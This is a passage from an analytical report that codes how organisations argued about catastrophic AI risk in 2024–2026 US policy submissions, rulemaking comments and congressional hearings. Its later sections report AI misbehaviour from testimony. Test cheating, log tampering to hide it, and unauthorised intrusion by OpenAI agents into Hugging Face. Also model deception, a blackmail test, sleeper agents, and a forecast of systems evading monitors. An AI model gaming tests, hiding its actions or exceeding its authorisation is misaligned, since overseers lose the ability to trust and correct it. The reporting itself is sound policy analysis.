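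It asked for a federal regulator to license any developer training a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Application developers and large data centres would also need licences. The regulator would ban superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems.

ControlAI framed these demands in the administration's language. It argued that narrower AI tools could deliver the economic growth and national security that Trump's order called for, while superintelligence would threaten "the security and continued existence of the United States". It also appealed to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker by proposing an international agreement under which other countries would accept American safety standards.

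Anthropic was more restrained. According to Just Security, it wrote that new AI systems were moving towards abilities that could help people develop biological or cyber weapons, and asked the government to assess advanced models quickly for such misuse. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The passage on weapons is arguably an affirmation, because Anthropic describes a growing danger and asks the government to act, though a strict coder would object that a biological weapon need not cause mass death.

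The Center for AI Policy proposed exercises in which AI developers would have to respond to simulated emergencies, including drone attacks and cyberattacks that use AI. It also wanted a clear definition of frontier AI so that national security rules would cover the most dangerous models. These proposals suggest serious concern, but Just Security's account of them doesn't describe mass death or loss of control.

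Two other organisations used even more general language. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) wanted powerful systems to "stay under human control" while the United States kept its lead. METR, a research group that has advised leading AI developers on safety policies, asked the government to "plan soberly" for the risks and opportunities of more capable AI. Neither organisation said in these passages how likely it thought a disaster was.

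### Andreessen Horowitz and MIRI, point by point

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also responded. Its chief executive had told senators in 2023 that extinction was the most likely result of building superhuman AI too soon. In *Response to RFI*, a one-paragraph summary of its submission, MIRI says that AI poses existential risks to humanity. The table compares the two organisations' summaries.

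| Subject | Andreessen Horowitz | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Rules on model development rest on "speculative fear" | AI poses existential risks |
| Main target of policy | People who use AI to break the law | The spread of dangerous AI |
| Government capacity | An institute offering startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools | More capacity to govern AI |
| China | A rival that could overtake the United States | Keep the American lead, and coordinate with China on governing AI |
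| Open models | Support them | Restrict dangerous AI from spreading |
| Startups and state laws | Protect startups, and let the federal government lead | No proposal mentioned |

The two organisations agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both want the United States to lead in AI, and both want a larger role for the federal government in some form. Andreessen Horowitz also accepts part of the third premise, that bad actors will misuse AI. However, the laws it cites as relevant, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, suggest that it has smaller crimes in mind.

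They disagree most directly about the fourth premise, weak safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz thinks government should enforce existing laws and fill any gaps. It compares AI to computers, since no law dictates how to build a computer but using one to hurt someone is illegal. The comparison leaves out products that the government regulates before anyone uses them, such as medicines, which Bengio and Russell had cited to senators.

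*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains why MIRI's researchers would find enforcement inadequate. It lists four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime uses AI to keep power permanently. Criminal law is designed mainly for misuse, and even there the threat of prison is unlikely to deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. The threat also has no obvious application to an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

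MIRI's and Andreessen Horowitz's proposals also conflict on open models, because MIRI's restrictions could cover some of the models that Andreessen Horowitz wants people to share freely. The firm says open models are good for competition and transparency, but even if those benefits are large, a particular release could still be too dangerous. Settling the conflict would require evidence on whether a particular model makes mass harm easier, which NTIA had looked for a year earlier.

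On other points, the two organisations address different questions. Andreessen Horowitz argues that regulating model development "does not directly protect consumers". MIRI could agree, since its proposals are meant to prevent a catastrophe. The firm's point about startups without lawyers could also be true even if the risk of extinction is high. MIRI doesn't explain in its summary how a government could limit the spread of dangerous AI without burdening small companies that pose no danger.

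MIRI also wrote that its recommendations would strengthen American governance "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". This is plausible for some of them. A government that knows more about AI can also deal better with cyberattacks, and many people who dismiss extinction risk want the United States to keep its technological lead. The claim is harder to defend for restrictions on the spread of AI, because someone who considered catastrophe almost impossible would see mostly drawbacks unless smaller dangers justified the restrictions.

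MIRI had as strong a reason as any organisation to argue only about extinction, yet it also argued from national interest. Companies writing to the same administration would have had even less reason to discuss extinction, whatever they believed.

### Alliance for the Future's reasons for doubt

Alliance for the Future opposed regulation but still discussed the danger directly in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). It wrote that there is no evidence for extreme scenarios "such as AI becoming an uncontrollable existential threat", and gave several reasons for doubting the danger and the people who warn about it.

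The first argument is that people feared earlier inventions too, and societies became much better off even though criminals and armies used many of them. This gives some reason to distrust predictions of disaster, particularly those that resemble past ones. But the argument depends on which technologies belong in the comparison. The Alliance chose printing, electricity and telephones, while ControlAI compared superintelligence to nerve gas and lab-grown plagues. There also can't be a historical example of a technology that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

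The Alliance then claimed that a tiny group of safety researchers publish papers that "largely consist of rigged experiments" designed to support their own claims. If true, this would weaken the evidence for the third premise, that some AI systems will pursue unintended aims. People could test the claim by repeating an experiment without the instructions or incentives that supposedly produced the alarming behaviour, but the Alliance didn't name any experiment for officials to check. Even if the experiments were flawed, that would not show that AI systems are safe.

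The Alliance suggested that companies encourage these fears to win regulations that restrict their competitors. This suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for AI models. But it fits the 2025 submissions poorly, because OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership and both OpenAI and Google wanted relief from state rules.

The Alliance's last reason was that AI was at an early stage and "still not widely deployed", so people could only speculate, often inaccurately, about its risks. Yet OpenAI had told the White House a day earlier that more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT. The Alliance's broader point is better, because officials can easily write bad rules for problems they haven't seen. But that uncertainty also undermines its claim that AI's benefits "dramatically outweigh" the downsides, because nobody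 can say by how much the benefits exceed risks that can't yet be estimated.

Much like Andreessen Horowitz, the Alliance also argued that technology is neutral and that laws should target misuse, just as the law bans drunk driving and not cars. It predicted that future weapons would need AI with "substantial autonomy" because human decision-makers might be too slow. It didn't explain how people would keep control of such weapons, and laws against misuse don't help to answer that question.

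Most of the Alliance's submission covered other subjects, including open-source models, copyright, foreign treaties and the cost of complying with 50 sets of state laws. Even so, it gave officials reasons they could examine, which a16z's summary did not.

### Present harms

Several organisations wanted the government to deal with existing harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, asked for stronger safeguards on the government's own use of AI and for attention to privacy and discrimination. CDT (2025) also presented protection as good for innovation, arguing that people would trust valid and reliable AI systems more and so use them more.

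CDT also opposed limits on open models. Just Security reports its argument that restricting them now "would not improve public safety" and would cede leadership to foreign adversaries. The second claim is a competitiveness argument, from a group that supports regulation in other areas. The first claim, that restrictions wouldn't work, is compatible with believing that some models are dangerous.

*How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarises other submissions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, wanted public consultation before federal agencies buy AI systems and warned against "overly broad regulations" that would expand copyright. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for limits on AI that violates civil rights and for federal oversight of safety protocols for advanced AI. The Open Markets Institute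 wanted the government to block some mergers. In *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, it accused the administration of equating innovation with protecting monopolies.

None of these passages claims that present harms deserve attention instead of catastrophe, so none is an other-harms argument in the strict sense. Janet Haven made that argument at the Senate's forum in 2023, when the senators had put doomsday on the agenda, but it would have had little purpose in a consultation about American dominance.

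### What two firms had said earlier

OpenAI's submission omits much of what the company's leaders had said earlier. Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In December 2023, Aleksander Mądry described to senators his plans to test models for persuasion and autonomous action as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

By March 2025, the only dangers OpenAI still attributed to frontier models in general were cyberattacks and weapons. It mentioned "malign influence" as something to look for in foreign models, and it didn't mention autonomous AI as a danger. It discussed Chinese control of AI far more than loss of human control. It also proposed a voluntary partnership for companies instead of the licensing agency Altman had previously requested.

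OpenAI may still have believed in the danger despite these omissions. It wanted preemption, so it had little to gain by reminding officials why some states were trying to regulate it. But an official who read only this submission would not have learned that the company's chief executive had warned of human extinction.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had publicly taken the opposite view. On its website, the firm states beneath the listing for an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that AI "won't doom humanity". In 2023, Martin Casado, one of its partners, gave senators his reasons for doubting the danger. Three months before the consultation closed, he used a commentary in *Fortune* to urge officials to base policy on evidence instead of "existential angst" (Casado, 2024, *a16z partner Martin Casado*).

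The summary of the firm's submission includes none of Casado's reasons, likely because the firm saw no need to persuade an administration that had already revoked Biden's order. The firm was still interested in the subject. In August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed in *The State of American AI Policy* why people had, in their view, wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk.

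Google also said more about loss of control elsewhere, in a report on its safety practices. The report describes thresholds for "deceptive alignment", which roughly means that an AI appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Google didn't raise this danger when it asked the White House to preempt state laws on frontier models. It may have thought its own precautions were sufficient, which would be a reason to reject the fourth premise, but it didn't argue this in its case for preemption.

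### The submissions coded

The coding in the table is based on complete submissions where possible, and otherwise on summaries or passages quoted by other writers. The longer submissions all mention the subject at least briefly, so none of them is counted as silent.

| Organisation | What it argued about danger | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models worsen cyber and weapons risks; severity not described | Cost, competitiveness, jurisdiction; raised the subject without a clear position |
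| Google | AI can help bad actors, but policymakers gave risks too much attention | Cost, competitiveness, jurisdiction; raised the subject without a clear position |
| Meta | None in the passage | Competitiveness |
| Business Roundtable | None in the passages | Cost, jurisdiction |
| Center for Data Innovation | Federal safety standards would prevent conflicting state rules | Competitiveness, jurisdiction |
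| True Ventures | None in the passage | Cost |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on developers rest on "speculative fear" | Cost, competitiveness, jurisdiction, probably bare dismissal |
| R Street | Rules should not rest on hypothetical harms | Cost, competitiveness, jurisdiction, possibly bare dismissal |
| Cato Institute | None in its two main points | Cost, competitiveness |
| Alliance for the Future | Denies that evidence supports uncontrollable AI | Direct dispute, cost, competitiveness, jurisdiction |
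| ControlAI | Superintelligence threatens human survival | Affirmation |
| MIRI | AI poses existential risks | Affirmation |
| Anthropic | AI is moving towards helping people develop biological weapons | Possibly affirmation |
| Center for AI Policy | Developers should prepare for AI-enabled attacks | None |
| ARI | Powerful AI must stay under human control | Raised the subject without a clear position |
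| METR | Government should plan for the risks of more capable AI | None |
| CDT | Restricting open models now would not improve safety | Competitiveness |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | None in the passage | Possibly cost |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Government should oversee safety protocols for advanced AI | None |
| Open Markets Institute | None in the passages | None |

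## Two proceedings about rules: the 2024 reporting proposal and the 2025 deregulation inquiry

People commenting on the AI Action Plan could ask for almost anything, but two other proceedings dealt specifically with rules. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. A year later the White House asked which existing federal rules hold AI back. Both proceedings invited complaints about cost and legal authority. The Commerce Department, however, justified its proposal partly by the danger of AI-made weapons. Because this was a proposed rule, an opponent who gave good reasons to doubt that danger could expect a reply.

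### What developers would have reported

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and took comments until 11 October under docket BIS-2024-0047. The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. They would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days.

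BIS intended to ask how companies protected their model weights from theft and what they had learned from red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. It wanted results on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain biological weapons. The reports could have revealed such abilities, but the proposal would not have stopped a company from training or releasing a model that had them.

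### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

BIS relied for statutory authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry to supply what national defence requires. Section 705 allows the president to collect information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support defence.

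BIS argued that makers of tanks, satellites and security software already used AI and would need more powerful models to compete internationally. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries or terrorists who might use the models to develop weapons. Only this last reason depends on what adversaries or terrorists could do with AI, so a commenter who refuted it would have left most of the legal case intact.

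The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the proposal an abuse of emergency powers and objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". In a separate statement published by its affiliate Americans for Prosperity, the foundation's analyst Thomas Kimbrell said the Act was meant for "times of war or national emergency".

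Critics had accused Biden of exceeding his powers before the proposal came out. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", with witnesses from R Street and the Cato Institute (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Another witness, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, titled his testimony *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

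The most detailed version of the legal objection came after the comment period, in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University (Mehra, 2025). Mehra argued from the Act's purpose. Its main powers concern the supply of critical goods, and presidents have mostly used them for such goods, including minerals in the 1950s, an oil pipeline in the 1970s and ventilators in 2020. Biden's order instead demanded disclosures, partly on the grounds of fraud, discrimination and job losses. Mehra also complained that the order treated AI as a "speculative future threat". This was a legal point rather than a bare dismissal of the risk, since Mehra was arguing that the Act does not cover crises that have yet to emerge.

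Some of Mehra's evidence helps BIS. Mehra quotes the Act as covering defence needs "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies, which undercuts Kimbrell's claim. Mehra also says Congress repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 2001 attacks. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible source for the reporting requirements.

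The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) explained that under the existing regulations, nobody had to report until BIS sent a survey. BIS had sent AI companies one such survey in January 2024. The 2024 proposal would have made reporting automatic.

Bullock (2024) defended the rule's legality in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. He conceded that the government had mainly used section 705 for one-off studies, including one of the AI industry in 1994. But he found nothing in the Act that bars ongoing surveys or limits the Act to increasing defence production. He thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal.

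One of Bullock's precedents is weak. He notes that presidents have used the Act to stop Chinese investors from acquiring American semiconductor companies, but Mehra explains that Congress added that power in a separate amendment in 1988, so we can infer little about section 705 from its use. His argument from the text is better, because BIS had to show only that the information was necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, and a question about biological weapons has a fairly clear link to defence. But BIS had also reserved the right to ask about subjects it hadn't listed, and some of those questions might have been harder to justify.

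A person can make the legal objection and still take the danger seriously. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) warned of catastrophic risks and supported the reports, but also urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the courts had no rule to review.

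### Cost and confidentiality

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Three trade associations calculated that this came to about 333 hours per company, which they all considered too low. CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024) and the software association SIIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for them once a year.

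None of the three associations offered its own estimate, although the Chamber had surveyed its members. The Chamber also misread BIS's figure when it called 333 hours the maximum per company. That is the lowest average BIS's numbers allow, since the same 5,000 hours divided among five companies would be 1,000 each. Even 1,000 hours is only about half of one employee's working year, which is little for a company that can afford to train one of the world's largest models. The Chamber explained that the work might take longer because a company would need help from its engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers. This supports less frequent reports, and none of the associations asked BIS to drop reporting altogether.

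SIIA worried about startups as well. BIS had already pointed out that only well-resourced companies had enough computing power to reach the thresholds. More companies could reach them as computing gets cheaper, but BIS planned to update the thresholds.

Companies had a stronger case on confidentiality. They would have sent BIS their security measures and test results, and BIS proposed to accept notifications by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password is sent to the same inbox and someone breaks into it. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports exempted from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had promised to treat them as confidential under the Act, though the president could still release information if withholding it would harm national defence. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also asked for an encrypted platform. Fear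 of leaks is therefore weak evidence of whether a commenter wanted regulation, and it fits none of the nine categories.

Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. She argued that some models trained with less computing power could pose "far greater risks" than larger ones, and that BIS should use performance instead. That would have been hard to combine with requiring notice before training, because nobody can measure a model's performance before it is trained. Her objection also assumes that some models are dangerous, and it could have led to a broader rule.

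### Whether anyone denied the danger

None of the ten comments below denies the danger, either in the full text or in the passages coded. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation came closest when it stressed that AI "does not constitute an emergency" that would warrant such measures. Someone could agree with that and still expect a catastrophe in ten years. The foundation gave no reason to think AI is harmless and was arguing about the use of emergency powers, so the passage counts as a jurisdiction argument.

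| Commenter | Position on the reports | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Withdraw the rule; the government lacks clear authority | Cost, jurisdiction |
| CCIA | Report less often and protect the data | Cost, silence |
| SIIA | Report less often, so that American innovation does not fall behind | Cost, competitiveness, silence |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Report once a year | Cost, silence |
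| Center for Data Innovation | Use performance thresholds and ease duties on open-source projects | Cost, silence |
| Encode Justice | Support the rule and allow extra reports around a model's release | Silence |
| Center for AI Policy | Support quarterly reports because future models could be catastrophic | Affirmation |
| Future of Life Institute | Expand the reports, since one biological attack could be catastrophic | Affirmation |
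| Palisade Research | Add forecasts of dangerous abilities | Possibly affirmation |
| IAPS | Allow outsiders to report and cover sudden breakthroughs | None |

The total number of comments in the docket is unconfirmed, but among the critics in the table, only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted BIS to abandon the rule. The others wanted to change it. Bullock likewise found that none of the leading AI developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports every six months and more time to answer, and OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

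The critics also had little need to discuss the dangers of AI. If a court had found that the Act did not authorise the rule, BIS would have lost however dangerous AI was. A trade association that wanted annual reports could make its case by citing only the staff hours that reporting would take.

Some comments on both sides leave out catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, strongly supports the rule in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* but never describes mass death or loss of control. It argues from national security and public safety, and reverses the usual competitiveness argument by claiming that the military can't adopt AI quickly unless it trusts the technology. It also cites a news report that one developer gave its safety team nine days to test a new model, then judged the model unsafe after releasing it. Under a quarterly schedule, BIS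 might not have heard about this for two and a half months.

Other supporters wanted to know what companies might leave out of their reports. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked BIS to collect the raw data from red-teaming. Chaudhry said companies tend to report averages, which can hide the rare result that matters most for biological attacks. Chaudhry and Palisade Research, which also expected AI to threaten national security, wanted a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposed a similar channel for staff and third parties.

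### The 2025 request about federal rules

Trump's AI Action Plan directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP published its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 26 September under docket number OSTP-TECH-2025-0067, with comments due by 27 October. All six questions were about barriers. OSTP asked which AI activities federal policy was holding up, which rules were responsible, and what waivers, legal changes or guidance would help. It asked commenters to cite the exact regulation where they could.

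Commenters therefore had to start from an existing federal rule. OSTP's examples were rules written on the assumption that a human doctor makes the diagnosis or a human driver steers the car. A company seeking faster approval for diagnostic software could answer every question without needing to mention extinction. Sceptics of catastrophic risk also had little to attack, since Biden's order and the reporting rule were both gone.

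Four organisations' comments show the kind of answer OSTP received. The codes cover passages only.

| Commenter | Argument | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity (2025) | Rules older than modern AI can slow innovation and the government's own use of AI | Cost |
| R Street Institute | Lighter regulation helps the United States keep its competitive edge | Competitiveness |
| International Center for Law & Economics (2025) | Compliance costs keep small firms out, and existing law covers most AI harms | Cost, jurisdiction |
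| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a letter by Richards (2025) | The Action Plan will accelerate innovation | None |

The International Center for Law & Economics came closest to the subject of danger. It claimed that existing law already deals with most AI-related harms, which could support a case against the fourth premise, weak safeguards. But the agencies it named, the Federal Trade Commission and the one that enforces equal employment law, deal with problems such as deceptive business practices and discrimination at work, and "most" harms could easily leave out the worst ones. The center also warned that badly designed rules can prohibit useful applications while missing real harms, which people who fear catastrophe could accept as advice on how to write a rule.

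OSTP left some room to defend safety rules. It wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation", and asked how to change incompatible rules "while preserving regulatory objectives". A safety group could have answered that an approval process for medical AI should keep its testing requirements, or that unclear law calls for federal safety standards. None of the four does this in the passages coded, but all four generally favour lighter regulation, so this is not evidence that no one else did.

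OSTP said it would not respond to individual submissions, and the Action Plan required it only to work with other agencies on "appropriate action". An agency that later wanted to repeal a binding safety rule would normally have to propose the repeal and take comments, which would give the rule's supporters another chance to defend it.

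## Congressional hearings in 2025 and 2026

The administration's aim of American dominance in AI also shaped Congress's hearings in spring 2025, where witnesses argued mostly about China and state laws. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and a Senate subcommittee was taking sworn testimony about AI that exceeds its instructions. The table lists the main hearings and, for comparison, one held by New York City.

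| Date | Body | Title or subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| 21 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership | Sean Heather (U.S. Chamber of Commerce), Adam Thierer (R Street), Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute) |
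| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on China | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee | The AI Security Landscape | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor) and others |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Rogue AI | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) |
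| 5 October 2026 | New York City Council | Risks of AI | Former AI company researchers and staff of four AI companies |

### Altman's return to the Senate

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the May 2025 Commerce hearing, wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). All four witnesses ran companies that sold AI or the computing power behind it.

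Fortune (2025) reported that Altman stressed to largely friendly lawmakers that ill-considered regulations must not slow American AI down. Two years earlier, he had asked senators to create a licensing agency. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, notes the change and writes that all four executives urged a hands-off approach.

Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to help develop AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

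Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists export controls, energy, privacy, deepfakes, copyright and jobs among the subjects discussed. It doesn't list mass death or loss of control, though its entries for "adversarial AI" and "regulatory standards" could cover either. Neither the summary nor the two news reports describe a witness disputing the danger.

In his filed statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said OpenAI's mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. He was still planning for human-level AI, so his new position on regulation didn't rest on doubts about the first premise, capability.

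### State laws and the ten-year ban

House Republicans voted for a 10-year ban on state AI regulation the week before the Energy and Commerce hearing. In *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, Schakowsky (2025) called the ban a "big handout to Big Tech" and said state laws protect people's privacy and help stop scams. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Gus Bilirakis, warned that heavy-handed rules could kill the next great American startup and hand leadership to China, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

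Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told the subcommittee that American AI companies were "getting squeezed" between European rules and state laws. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in less than five months. Like OpenAI's count in March, this figure doesn't show how many would become law.

R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* reports that the Chamber of Commerce was also concerned about European regulation and its imitators, while the Democrats' witness called states the only protection against abuses by big technology companies. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarised the hearing, reports that supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued that inconsistent laws would burden startups and split the national market.

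The arguments for the ban on state AI laws were about jurisdiction and cost. Its defenders would have had to discuss catastrophe only if someone had objected that the ban would also block state laws meant to prevent one. In the published accounts, critics instead talked about privacy, scams and corporate power. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, writes that members and witnesses "sounded many familiar notes", including Republican criticism of the European Union's AI Act and the wish to stay ahead of China.

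The ban did not become law. In December 2026 a public panel in Washington debated a narrower measure, a three-year preemption clause in a proposed Frontier AI Act. The panelists were not giving testimony. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He wanted states to keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

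Fiefia's division of responsibility gives the federal government a role because the danger is large, whereas Thierer had argued for limiting the states because their rules were a burden. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, like Thierer, objected to the burden of state rules. He warned that conflicting requirements could be especially costly for small businesses and called for one national standard.

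### China and the blackmail test

The House Select Committee on China called a hearing to examine how America could outpace authoritarian countries in AI (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). Mahnken (2025) opened his *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* with the long-term rivalry that he expected to shape the world's political order.

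In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would be "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He cited competition with China but did not treat it as an objection to safety rules.

Arguing for regulation, Beall blamed the country's lack of nuclear energy largely on regulatory overcorrection and suggested that "smart guardrails" now could prevent a similar overreaction to AI, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. This argument should appeal to a company that fears heavy rules, provided it thinks a serious accident is possible.

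Members of the committee raised loss of control themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", according to an account by Peter Wildeford reproduced in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", AI systems that could behave normally for months before activating.

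Dunn asked a more specific question than the senators had asked about superhuman AI in July 2023, because his was about experiments that bear on the third premise, route to harm. An opponent could have replied that researchers had contrived the blackmail scenario. Alliance for the Future had told the White House in March that safety experiments were largely "rigged", but in the published accounts, no one makes that objection to Dunn.

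### Hearings before the break-in

Two House hearings on 17 December 2025 dealt with AI misuse. At the one on biosecurity, chairman John Joyce praised AI's promise for medicine but said the government must keep assessing whether safeguards were adequate. Representative Dan Crenshaw thought the discussion had dwelt on "all sorts of scary things" and asked how AI could help identify biological threats, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

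In testimony filed for the other hearing and published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google described how it constantly attacks its own Gemini models to find weaknesses. The testimony concerned hidden instructions that trick a model into revealing sensitive information. Google said that protecting a model takes several layers of defence, but it did not claim that its precautions would stop a catastrophe.

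Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing* (2026) reports that the June 2026 hearing covered how advanced AI helps both attackers and defenders. One witness's written testimony, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), described a shift from typing requests into chatbots to deploying agents that work on their own. Its example was a suspected Chinese-linked attacker who had used an agent that mapped Asian technology companies' systems and chose its own tools.

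Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers, added that foreign rivals could train on an American model's outputs to copy its abilities without its protections. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as warning that they could use those abilities against American infrastructure. In these arguments China was now a source of danger as well as a competitor, but in every example a person had chosen the target.

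### Evidence from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the 2023 Judiciary hearings, investigated the attack and chaired the September hearing on rogue agents. A photograph in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) shows all five witnesses taking an oath.

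Painter, whose organisation had investigated the attack, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and some 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter also said agents often work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI.

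This is good evidence for part of the third premise, since the agents pursued something OpenAI hadn't intended and concealed it. It also supports the fourth premise, about weak safeguards. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth, about severity, because cheating on a test is far less severe than killing millions of people.

The attack also bears on Andrew Ng's argument in 2023 that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law. Kokotajlo (2026) says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their tasks and did it anyway, so knowing a rule wasn't enough to make them follow it. They had also received some training meant to align them with human aims, and their scores on alignment tests looked reasonable. Ng could still reply that breaking into a company is far easier to explain than adopting a plan to exterminate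 humanity.

Hobbhahn described research in which models knowingly deceived people while pursuing other goals. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Another model might be able to translate this reasoning, but Hobbhahn considered that a brittle solution.

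### Kokotajlo's path from cheating to catastrophe

Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, connected this evidence to a much larger danger:

1. AI companies automate their research. He put the chance of this at about 50 percent by the end of 2028.
2. They run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people depend on the agents' own explanations of what is happening.
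3. Harmful aims become harder to detect, because the systems recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning becomes less informative, and they get better at altering records.
4. These systems design their successors, which companies and the military then rely on.

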